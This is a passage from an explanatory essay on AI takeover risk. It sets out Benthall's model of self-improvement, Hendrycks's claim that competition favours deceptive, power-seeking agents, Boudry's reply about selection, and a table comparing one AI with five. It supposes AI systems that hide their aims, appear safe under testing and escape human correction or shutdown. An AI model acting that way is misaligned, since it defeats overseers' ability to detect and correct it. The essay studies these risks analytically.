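Suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 1 and each year puts effort equal to a tenth of its intelligence into improving itself. After fifty years, its intelligence reaches about 148 if the difficulty of improvement stays at 1, but only 6 if the difficulty rises in step with its intelligence. Benthall argues that difficulty could well rise in this way, because a system will find the easy improvements first. Growth could still speed up if difficulty rose more slowly than effort.

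Benthall admits this is not a decisive argument against an explosion. Nobody has a unit for measuring intelligence, so it is hard to say what a rise from 1 to 6 would mean. We also can't tell from the history of firms how fast self-improvement would get harder for an AI, because firms have always depended on human minds working at human speed.

### One AI or many

Competition between AI systems would let people replace a bad one, but it would also put pressure on all of them. In a 2023 paper, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued that companies and governments will adopt whichever AI agents help them beat their rivals, and will let those agents make more and more decisions. He expects the most successful agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and weakly bound by moral rules.

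Boudry and Simon Friederich answer that the result depends on who does the selecting. Natural selection tends to produce selfish animals, but dog breeders usually select friendly ones. Developers, customers and regulators still decide which AI systems survive, and most of them want safe ones. Boudry points out that air travel became much safer although airlines compete fiercely. He accepts that superintelligent AIs would be dangerous if people let them compete and reproduce without controlling which ones survive.

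The comparison with airlines is only partly reassuring, because an AI's aims can be hidden from users in a way that plane crashes are not hidden from passengers. Boudry himself quotes Darwin's remark that breeders can act only on "external and visible characters". Developers who choose between AI systems by testing their behaviour may select some that are good at looking safe.

Whether several AIs are safer than one depends largely on whether well-behaved systems could stop a dangerous one. Suppose each AI has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, independent of the others. The last column shows the case where competition doubles each system's risk.

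| | One AI | Five AIs at 10% each | Five AIs at 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one is dangerous | 10% | 41% | 67% |
| Chance that most are dangerous | 10% | 0.9% | 5.8% |

A single AI is safer if one dangerous AI can do irreversible harm before the others react, but five are safer if a safe majority can contain the dangerous ones, even when competition makes each of the five twice as risky. Having five loses much of this advantage if developers copy one another's methods closely enough to reproduce the same flaw in all of them.

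Similar considerations apply to world government. Hanson notes that it could suppress war and deal with global problems, but would also be a single point of failure and could entrench a tyranny.

A single AI still faces selection pressure if it selects among variants of itself. The variants that pass its tests will survive, whether or not they share its goals, and people will no longer choose which ones do. With no competing system to turn to, people could correct a serious mistake only if they had kept the power to change the AI or switch it off.
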